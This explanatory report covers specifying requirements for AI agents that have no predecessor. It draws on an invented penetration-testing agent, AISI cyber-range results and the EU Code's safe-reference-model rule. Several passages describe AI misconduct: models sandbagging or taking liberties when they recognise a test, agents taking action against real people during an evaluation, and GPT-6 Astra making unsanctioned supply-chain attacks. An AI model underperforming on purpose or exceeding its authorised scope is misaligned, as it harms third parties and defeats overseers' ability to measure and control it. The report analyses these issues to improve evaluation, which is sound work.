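# How to specify requirements for AI systems that have no predecessor

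## What is a requirement, and when does an AI system have no predecessor?

In engineering, a requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do, what it must not do, or what its makers must show about it. Engineers write requirements before and during development, and buyers, regulators and developers use them to decide whether to accept the result. For most products, engineers draw heavily on existing systems when writing requirements. Someone specifying a new lift or payroll program can copy the limits set for earlier ones, reuse their tests and look up how they failed. A predecessor is an earlier system similar enough in capability, use and setting for its record to be evidence about the new one. Some recent AI systems have no full predecessor, especially those that work on computer networks for hours with little supervision.

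A few terms from the field come up often. A model is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. For example, it may run a command, read the result and pick the next command. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse, limiting who has access to it, or isolating it from other machines. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable models names the abilities it regards as dangerous and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "Critical" level for cyber ability.

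To make ways of writing requirements easier to compare, this report uses an invented product, the example agent, which looks for security weaknesses in computer networks. A security firm built the agent on a model it rents from an AI developer, and runs it for companies that license it to examine their own networks. The customer's security team starts each run, gives the agent a list of the machines and accounts it may touch (its authorised scope) and receives a report at the end. Within that scope, the agent may scan machines, read their settings and break in far enough to prove that a weakness is real. It may not change or delete data, copy the customer's files to an outside address, or touch the systems of suppliers or other outsiders, even if the customer's network connects to them. A run takes hours and involves hundreds of commands that nobody approves individually. The agent completes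 1 million runs a year across all customers, so a mistake it makes once in 100,000 runs happens about ten times a year.

### From a wish to a statement that someone can check

NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* calls a want an expectation until it is written as a "shall" statement. Engineers collect the expectations of the people concerned, analyse them and convert them into requirements. "The agent should be careful with customer data" is an expectation, while "The agent shall not send files from the customer's network to any outside address" is a requirement, because two people with the same logs would agree on whether the agent had done so. NASA also holds that requirements are always quantitative, while expectations need not be. That standard is hard to meet for a first-of-its-kind AI system, because often nobody knows yet which number would be right.

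Each requirement needs an acceptance criterion, the evidence or result that counts as meeting it. NASA expects engineers to settle these criteria before they start checking the product. For the rule about files, the criterion might be 50,000 logged test runs with no outgoing transfers. But the requirement covers every run, including those never tested. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs could easily go undetected in testing and then recur every few weeks in service.

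Engineers check a product in two ways that are easy to confuse, verification and validation. NASA defines verification as proof, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that the product complies with each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product does what its customers and other stakeholders need, in the environment where they will use it. Engineers therefore verify a product against its approved requirements, and validate it against an early description of how people will operate the system. Suppose the example agent never sends a file outside, and so passes verification on that point, but its scans are heavy enough to crash old machines on the customer's network. More testing against the same requirement would never reveal the problem, because the requirement only covers sending files.

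The lack of a predecessor causes the most difficulty in validation. An engineer can verify a requirement with the statement and a way of measuring, but judging whether it was the right requirement takes knowledge of how the system behaves in use and what tends to go wrong. For a familiar product, that knowledge comes largely from earlier versions.

### Ability, limits on ability, and conduct

Requirements for AI systems can require an ability, restrict one, or govern conduct, and evidence that settles one kind of requirement can be nearly useless for another. "The agent shall find at least 80 per cent of the weaknesses planted in a test network" requires an ability, and success in a fair test is good evidence of it. "The model shall not be able to break into a well-defended network on its own unless access limits and monitoring are in place" restricts an ability or, failing that, attaches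 conditions to it. Failure in a test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a tester with better tools or more time might have got it to succeed. "The agent shall not touch machines outside its authorised scope" governs conduct, and it applies even if the agent can reach those machines. The evidence for it is the agent's behaviour over many runs, including runs in which breaking the rule would help it finish the task.

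For the example agent, the demand for ability conflicts with the limit on ability. Customers pay for a tool that can break in, but that same skill is a danger under the limit. A flat ban would eliminate the product, so the limit needs an "unless" clause, and preventing harm then depends largely on the safeguards and the rules of conduct.

The thing under test matters as much as the type of demand. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI to include the most capable models and the agents, groups of interacting agents and embodied systems built on them. A limit on ability usually applies to the model. The scope rule can only apply to the whole agent, including its tools, permissions and monitoring, because a model alone has no network access.

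### Precedented and unprecedented systems

Software engineers had terms for this kind of novelty well before today's AI systems. *Critical Code* (2010), a National Research Council study of software for the US Department of Defense, separates precedented from unprecedented systems. Office and back-office software is mostly precedented because many institutions have built it, so a manager can use their conventions to make engineering choices and plan far ahead. An unprecedented system is "not similar enough to the existing base of experience" for its builders to follow an established pattern throughout. They have to make engineering choices by finding and reducing engineering risk, which is high when the outcomes of a project's immediate commitments are hard to predict.

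A 2008 letter report from the National Research Council to the same department explains why early commitments are the most dangerous. The team has to decide early what the system must do and how its main parts fit together. When the system has precedents, experience and models built on it give the team a fair idea of where such a decision will lead. Without precedents, the team has to wait to find out, and under older procurement methods that could take until operational testing, years later, when a great deal of other work depended on the decision. Studies that the National Research Council cites in *Critical Code* found that repairing a defect late can cost up to two or three orders of magnitude more than repairing it early. The committee also warns against too much precision at the outset, because a thick specification can give "false comfort" and lead to scrapped work.

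The National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who in 1987 called it "fundamentally wrong" to assume that one can specify a satisfactory system in advance. A Defense Science Board panel led by Brooks concluded that same year that setting requirements is the hardest part of software development and needs repeated exchange between designers and users. All these studies recommend building in short cycles and revising the requirements as evidence arrives. IBM delivered a naval helicopter-to-ship weapons system in 45 cycles of about a month each, on time and under budget. Its engineers abandoned the sequential plan for the Space Shuttle's main flight software when needs changed, and used 17 cycles over 31 months.

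The committee itself describes the link between precedent and predictable results as a correlation drawn from experience, and the IBM projects are successes that advocates of the method chose to report. The best-known failure in *Critical Code* is the FBI's Virtual Case File, which the bureau scrapped in 2005 at a cost of 170 million dollars. Government auditors blamed, among other things, "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements". But replacing paper case files with a database was hardly unprecedented, so the case is better evidence about muddled requirements than about novelty. Even so, the argument seems right that a team cannot look up the consequences of a decision nobody has made before.

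This remedy is harder to apply to AI agents, for three reasons. First, the defence studies mainly address late, costly or useless software, and short cycles work well when a bad increment wastes a month, but a bad increment of the example agent could take down a customer's network. Second, the National Research Council observes that teams change and barter over requirements on almost every successful project. This is healthy for features, but a prohibition protects nobody if the developer may relax it once the model has violated it. Third, developers discover part of what a model can do only after training it, whereas in ordinary software the team decides what the program will be able to do.

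A new kind of system does not necessarily need a new way of writing requirements, though. *Defining safety requirements*, the University of York's guidance for robotic and autonomous systems, anticipates that engineers will use essentially standard approaches to specification in most cases. Engineers following it start from an understanding of how hazards may arise, then refine broad safety requirements into detailed ones. A team working without precedent can still write "shall" statements, but it lacks the knowledge to put into them.

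### Four ways of lacking a predecessor

*Critical Code* adds the qualification that most unprecedented systems contain large precedented parts. For example, drivers of the 2010 Toyota Prius reported brake malfunctions that turned out to come from software, and Toyota fixed them with a software update. A century of experience with cars was a good guide to much of that vehicle but a poor guide to its brake software. For AI systems, too, "no predecessor" covers several kinds of missing precedent, which can occur separately.

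The most obvious gap is a new level of ability. Suppose the AI developer replaces the model inside the example agent with one that finds previously unknown weaknesses in software that thousands of companies use. The agent's tools, customers and permissions stay the same, but its reports are now dangerous because a weakness it finds in one network may let attackers into many others. The requirements for the earlier version didn't need to address this danger.

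A system can also act in a new way without any gain in the underlying model's ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. A developer who has measured how often a chatbot refuses therefore can't assume that an agent built on the same model will refuse as often. In a long run, an early error can also shape hundreds of later commands. The same document describes the field of AI agents as generally lacking standardised safety practices, so developers have no settled practice to borrow.

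The setting can change while the system stays the same. An agent that has worked well on software companies' networks may next work at a hospital, where a scan that would only slow down an office computer could interrupt a device at a patient's bedside. NASA uses the term "relevant environment" for the part of the operating environment that engineers must reproduce to test the aspects of a product most at risk. The hospital's test network should include old medical devices, which someone who had only seen the agent at software companies might overlook.

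The last gap is the lack of an accident record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Eight had known incidents or reported security concerns, but the other 22 aren't necessarily safe. Four of the eight come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have the most consistent safety reporting according to the survey, so the count may partly reflect which companies publish and which attract scrutiny. Companies that disclosed no results may still have run tests. But an outsider who wants to base a requirement on the record of similar products will find very little for most of these agents.

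Four changes to the example agent show how the gaps come apart:

| Change | Ability | Way of acting | Setting | Accident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much stronger model replaces the old one | New | Familiar | Familiar | Covers the weaker model only |
| A chatbot that advised security staff becomes an agent, on the same model | Mostly known | New | Familiar | Covers advice only |
| The same agent moves from software firms to hospitals | Known | Familiar | New | None for hospitals |
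| The same agent has served the same customers for two years, but nobody collected reports of mishaps | Known | Familiar | Familiar | Missing |

The division isn't perfectly clean, because tools extend what a model can do. That is why the former chatbot's ability is only "mostly" known. Still, the division lets an engineer check each requirement for precedent separately. The hospital version can keep the ban on outgoing files word for word, along with its tests, but the permission to attempt break-ins has to be reconsidered for each device connected to a patient. The question of how similar is similar enough also arises in law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows developers, under conditions, to compare a new model with a "safe reference model".

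## Can a benchmark score serve as a requirement?

When engineers have no predecessor to copy limits from, a benchmark score is often the easiest number to put in a requirement. They can require an ability by writing "The model shall score at least N on benchmark B", or restrict one by writing "at most N" instead. Anyone who can run the benchmark can easily verify either requirement by comparing the result with N. But the score is only a proxy for what people want from the system. The example agent's customers want to know where their networks are weak, and everyone else wants assurance that the model inside it won't help criminals break in.

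Using the score for those purposes depends on four inferences: that B measures the ability in question, that its tasks resemble the real use, that N marks a real change in usefulness or danger, and that the score reflects the most the model can do rather than what one tester got it to do. A model can meet the requirement even if any of these inferences is wrong.

### What the score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Nobody can observe safety or hacking skill directly, so benchmark makers measure something else instead. Many safety benchmarks use the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that people often confuse such stand-ins with real-world outcomes. The paper points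 out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

The review also sorts the benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. In 170 of the 210 (81 per cent), the makers tested only risks they had defined in advance, often with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar risk, and only two searched for failures that nobody had foreseen. Sorting benchmarks this way takes judgement, but a few doubtful cases could not explain such a large imbalance. The imbalance matters most for a system without a predecessor, because its builders know least about what will go wrong.

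A more basic problem is that many benchmarks for agents don't state their rules precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents stated their rules precisely enough to prove, from a record of an agent's actions, that it had complied. In 61 per cent, the makers stated no security or safety rules and expected agents to follow common sense. Another 24 per cent gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The remaining 15 per cent had rules that someone could check. One such rule, for an airline's booking agent, is that the agent can't help once the customer has flown any part of the trip.

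An engineer who requires "at least 95 per cent" on one of the other benchmarks therefore adopts a set of unwritten rules, which could easily be wrong for the example agent. Customers pay this agent to break into computers within its authorised scope, which a common-sense rule might forbid. A high score might mean that the agent is too cautious to do its job.

Hong and colleagues drew their sample from one preprint server, using keyword searches that may have missed some benchmarks, and they favour engineering methods that need explicit rules. The vaguer benchmarks are also reasonable in some cases. Nobody can list every rule for a general-purpose assistant, so its makers have some reason to test common sense. That reason is weaker for a product with a narrow job. All the benchmarks with checkable rules in the review test agents built for one domain, such as airline bookings, where the tasks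 and tools are few enough to list. The example agent is only partly like these, since its job is narrow but its tools include a command line that can do almost anything.

### From the test to the place of use

Even a sound measure can mislead if the test tasks differ from the work. Yu and colleagues show how much the mix of requests matters. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of one benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of its requests for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm came up in about 0.05 per cent of queries and sexual content in 5.93 per cent. The calculation is then:

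- self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011, or about one query in 90,000
- sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009, or about one query in 110

(The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The model would meet a requirement to refuse at least 80 per cent of requests in every category, although one kind of failure would be about 800 times as common as the other. Frequency also doesn't determine which kind is worse. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or only on pass rates, and just 36 distinguish between levels of severity. A pass rate counts scanning one printer outside an agent's scope and shutting down a hospital's network as one failure each.

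Tests of hacking ability have a similar problem, because two tests can give different estimates of the same model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks each test a single skill in a self-contained setup, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps into a full attack. In July 2026 AISI reported on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the ranges, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out about three months earlier, in November 2025.

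One of AISI's ranges, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-style IT sections, so it never reached the industrial part of the test. A regulator who concluded from this failure that the model was no danger to industrial equipment would have been relying on weak evidence.

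Successful results need to be interpreted with the same care. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

### Saturation

Even if a benchmark has the right tasks, a threshold score of N may not stay meaningful for long. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Every serious candidate then meets an "at least N" requirement, and every new model exceeds an "at most N" requirement, whether or not it is more dangerous than the last.

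This happened to AISI's tests in 2026. The narrow suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them. AISI also uses the suite to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. (The research group METR publishes similar estimates for software work.) By May 2026 the suite was running out of tasks long enough for these estimates. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five every time.

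AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. AISI set the limit because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. With the limit, AISI can compare models over time, but it accepts that the scores understate what the models can do. The scores are therefore useful for tracking a trend but poorly suited to serve as an upper limit on ability.

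The ranges went the same way:

| Range | Task | Results reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | April: Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts. May: a newer version of it completed 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | April: Mythos Preview did not complete it. May: the newer version completed 3 of 10 |
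| Zero Energy | Takeover of a hardened company network with no planted route | December: GPT-5.6 Sol completed none, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 finished runs, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors each machine for attacks. The models started on an attacker's computer without login credentials and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research section. To do so, they formed hypotheses,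 ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the cybersecurity range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time AISI used it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored zero, and both of these scored 100 per cent, so the score can't rank them. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A requirement that mentioned only the score would treat the two models as equal, although the cheaper one would let an attacker make about two and a half times as many attempts for the same money.

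On Zero Energy, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks total. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the same two models on its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 (38 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). Both tests show a large gain, but a range with one final goal turns gradual improvement into a jump, while 226 separate challenges spread it out. An engineer who picks N from either test should ask how much of the pattern comes from the test's design.

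These results are strong evidence about the models but weaker evidence about real networks. Zero Energy had no security team to respond to the attack, and its network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked badly in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An engineer can't correct for these differences between the simulation and real networks by raising or lowering N.

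### One model, several scores

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, supplies tools and manages what the model can remember during a test. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights the gap between them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured about 63 per cent with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different developers, and 99.9 per cent with a harness whose memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

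If N is 80 per cent, the same model passes with one harness and fails with the other. Both scores are valid. Someone choosing between developers' models would want the standard harness, while someone asking what GPT-6 Astra can do at its best would want OpenAI's features. A usable requirement therefore has to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the token limit. For the example agent, the harness should be the one customers will get.

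Smaller differences can also matter when a score is close to the required limit. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had scored 73 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks. A few weeks later, Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 68.6 per cent in AISI's tests, on expert-level tasks from its advanced suite. The two figures may come from different sets of tasks. If so, a requirement of "at most 70 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks" would leave the developer to choose which set to use.

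Faults in the benchmark also change scores. The test problems, or published solutions to them, may have been in a model's training data. According to noze, an Italian technology company, GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark fell from 100 to 39 per cent after the benchmark's makers rebuilt it without vulnerabilities that were already public. Part of that drop may be because the model had memorised the old problems. The new problems may also be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

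Zero Energy had a different fault. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a badly configured router let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services without doing so. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the journalist Vishal Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The comparison between models is still largely valid if they all faced the same router. But the runs don't test a requirement such as "The model shall not be able to enter a hardened network from outside", because the models didn't have to get in the intended way. AISI plans to test the inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version.

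### Why low scores are hard to trust

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the most out of a model, through better tools, more computing time, different prompts or further training. With too little elicitation, the score understates the model's ability. Under an "at least N" requirement, the developer has a strong reason to correct this, since a low score means losing the sale. But under an "at most N" requirement a low score passes, so a developer who wants to release the model gains nothing from further elicitation.

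AISI's results show how much a score can depend on the number of tokens a model may use. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest narrow tasks under a 2.5-million-token limit, but solved it on every attempt without the limit. The model can also change under the same name. When AISI tested a checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, completions of The Last Ones rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten, and completions of Cooling Tower rose from none to three in ten. If a requirement had capped scores at the first version's level, Mythos Preview would have met it in April and failed it in May, with no new product name to prompt a retest.

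A score based on few attempts can also be misleading. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Someone who ran only ten attempts could therefore record a score of zero and conclude that the model lacked the ability. An attacker who made 30 attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Full elicitation can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. It then ran Zero Energy with the internet off.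 That seems the right decision, but a real attacker would have the internet, so safe testing may produce a lower score than misuse would. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for a different reason. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that the models behaved in ways it had not seen before, and can therefore probably do more than it has reported.

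Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A simulated network contains clues, such as an invented company with no staff using its computers. A model that notices them may behave differently than it would in service. It might hold back on a dangerous task, leading the tester to underestimate its ability. It might also take more liberties than usual because it has inferred that nothing real is at stake. More computing time would not reliably fix either problem, because a model can hold back however much time it has.

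Both problems are most serious for requirements of the form "must not be able to". GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs show that it can do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero could reflect a lack of ability, too few tokens, poor tools or deliberate underperformance. Lack of ability is the most likely explanation, since Irregular's separate tests also put the model well behind, but that conclusion relies on those tests and some judgement, not on the score alone.

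### What a low score can still rule out

Failure on easy tasks can be strong evidence of what a model can't do, unlike failure on hard ones. Taking over a hardened network involves many simpler skills, such as finding which machines are present and using a known weakness in one of them. If a model can't do those things after a skilled team has given it good tools, ample computing time and repeated attempts, it is very unlikely to manage the full attack. According to AISI, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. That was enough to conclude, without a five-month project like Zero Energy, that those models couldn't take over a hardened network alone.

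Used this way, a benchmark is a screen. A model that fails the easy tasks can skip the expensive tests, and a model that passes them goes on to harder ones. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. This use of benchmarks is sound, and most of the objections above don't apply to it, because a screen only has to be right about models that fall far short of being dangerous. It doesn't need a value of N that separates safe models from dangerous ones.

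The screen depends on the easy tasks being necessary steps towards the dangerous one, and testers can't reliably judge that from how easy the tasks are for people. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A model might fail a simple exercise but find a way around that step in a real attack. The tester should therefore use several tasks for each skill and repeat the screen for each new checkpoint.

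Screening also helps least with the models that cause the most concern. The strongest models now pass every easy cyber task, so they all go on to further testing. Screening is still useful for smaller and cheaper models, and the security firm might well want to build the example agent on one of those.

### A benchmark requirement for the example agent

Suppose the security firm uses a benchmark to specify the ability it requires. A careful requirement would read: "In ten runs on The Last Ones, using the tools and settings supplied to customers and no more than 100 million tokens per run, the agent shall complete the attack at least six times." This specifies the harness, the token budget and the number of runs, and two testers would agree on whether the agent had passed.

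Ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish agents that meet the requirement from those that don't. An agent that truly succeeds 60 per cent of the time would fail more than a third of such tests, and one that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time would pass about one in six. More runs would fix that at some expense, but the test still wouldn't match the job. An agent can complete The Last Ones by finding one route to the end, while a customer wants to hear about every serious weakness, including those on routes the agent didn't need. The range also has no fragile old machines that a heavy scan could crash. Planting weaknesses in copies of typical customers' networks would be a better test, and using real systems would be better still where the owner agrees. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes such an exercise, in which the institute had models look for configuration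 errors in its own cloud systems.

The score also doesn't measure the agent's conduct. An agent could complete all ten runs and then, while working for a customer, follow a connection into a supplier's network. More capable agents don't necessarily behave better. GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks more often. AISI simulated every action in that study and turned off OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity, so the rates don't carry over directly to customers' networks. The security firm would still need a separate test of the scope rule, with tempting machines just outside the scope.

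For the limit on ability, the firm could write that the underlying model "shall complete no runs of Zero Energy unless access limits and monitoring are in place". GPT-6 Astra has completed at least one run, so a firm that rents it can meet this requirement only by having those protections in place. The Zero Energy results can't help the firm judge the protections, because AISI disabled the model's cyber safeguards before the runs to measure its ability. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether those safeguards would stop an attacker.

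## Can a requirement say that a new model must be no riskier than an earlier one?

Choosing a limit for a benchmark score is hard when nobody knows how much ability is too much. A developer can avoid the choice by requiring that a new model be no riskier than an earlier one that people have already accepted. The developer then only has to compare the two.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, contains a detailed rule of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, lists four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Normally a developer assesses all four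 in full before putting a model on the market. Appendix 2 reduces this work if the model compares well with a "safe reference model" and so counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on manipulation but not on cyber-attacks.

### Which models can serve as a reference

A safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, either its developer has completed the full assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, or the model was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Second, the developer making the comparison must know enough about the reference model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know enough about its own models, but it will rarely know that much about a rival's.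 Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

"Assessed" here means assessed by the developer. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, but the appendix doesn't require the office to approve it. Independent evaluators normally take part in the full assessment, so the judgement isn't the developer's alone. However, a developer that searches and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them.

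The clause for older models is weaker still. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models of the time. A developer can use a model of that generation as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. There is a reasonable argument for this, because millions of people have used these models and their record is evidence. But that record mostly covers how people used them then, and a year without incidents as a chatbot is poor evidence about the same model when it can use a command line. A model that few people have examined closely will also easily meet the reasonable-grounds condition. The clause matters less as frontier models improve, because only fairly weak new models can now match a reference from early 2025.

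### The three tests, with two invented models

A new model must pass three tests against its reference. It fails the scenario test if the developer can reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm. For the score test, the developer runs light-weight, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any of them, within a "negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. The new model fails the last test if known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, or anything else, give reason to think that the risk has materially grown.

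The developer must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference. The Code gives no figures for "negligible", "minor" or "sufficiently wide", and some of these terms loosen the test while others tighten it. Two engineers with the same scores could therefore disagree about whether a model has passed.

The rule suits families of models trained together. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates it with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, where the developer demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Suppose that the AI developer behind the example agent has fully assessed one model for cyber risk, and now has a smaller sibling and a more capable successor to release:

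| | Assessed reference | Smaller sibling | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (500 tasks) | 71% | 64% | 78% |
| Cyber skills (500 tasks) | 58% | 49% | 74% |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring, customer checks | The same | The same |
| New route to serious harm | – | None foreseen | Finds unknown weaknesses in widely used software |
| Outcome | – | Similarly safe | Full assessment |

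With 500 tasks per benchmark, luck alone could move the gap between two models by about six points. The sibling trails the reference by seven points on one benchmark and nine on the other, so it is probably weaker. Smaller models may be easier to talk out of a refusal, so the developer also checks for that and finds no difference, and the sibling passes.

A sibling only two points behind would be harder to clear, because the developer would need nine times as many tasks, or 4,500 per benchmark, to shrink the uncertainty from six points to two. The rule's lightweight tests therefore work best for identifying models that are clearly weaker.

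The successor fails both the score test and the scenario test, so all of the Code's duties apply. Appendix 2 doesn't limit how capable a successor may be, list the safeguards that would make a score of 74 per cent acceptable, or describe what evidence would be enough. The developer has to find those answers in its own criteria for acceptable risk, mainly tiers of capability that it defines under another part of the Code. With much better safeguards, the successor might still pose less risk than the reference, so failing the comparison doesn't show that it is too dangerous. But the developer can't use the shortcut on that basis.

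A new way of acting is harder to detect with the tests than a new level of ability. Suppose the developer assessed the reference model as a chatbot and sells the sibling with access to a command line. The sibling's benchmark scores could be lower, and its safeguards could look the same in the documentation. Whether it qualifies then depends on whether the developer foresees how an agent could do harm that a chatbot couldn't.

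### What the developer gains, and for how long

A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties:

- having independent evaluators test it for that risk
- giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards
- updating the report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified
- publishing a summary of the report

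The developer must still identify risks, run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how the reference and the new model meet the criteria. All four exemptions remove some outside scrutiny, and the main evidence that this scrutiny is unnecessary is the developer's own comparison. Relying on that comparison seems acceptable for the smaller sibling, where the gap between the models is large and the reference has had an outside evaluation. It is harder to defend when the gap is small and the reference is an older model that nobody assessed.

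A reference can lose its status, for example if criminals use the assessed model in a major attack and the developer then has reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The developer would have six months to find another reference for the sibling or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Six months is a long time in this field. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview on one simulated attack, for example, doubled between April and May 2026. The developer can't simply wait, though, because the European Commission counts a reference and the models that rely on it as "similar models", and a serious incident with a similar model is a reason to update the sibling's report within a reasonable time.

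### Could small increases add up?

If every approved model could become the reference for the next, the rule would let risk build up gradually. Suppose a developer dismissed a two-point rise in cyber skills as minor at each release. After ten releases the score would have climbed from 58 to 78 per cent, higher than the score of the successor that failed the comparison outright. The same worry applies to medical devices that regulators clear by comparison with one already on sale.

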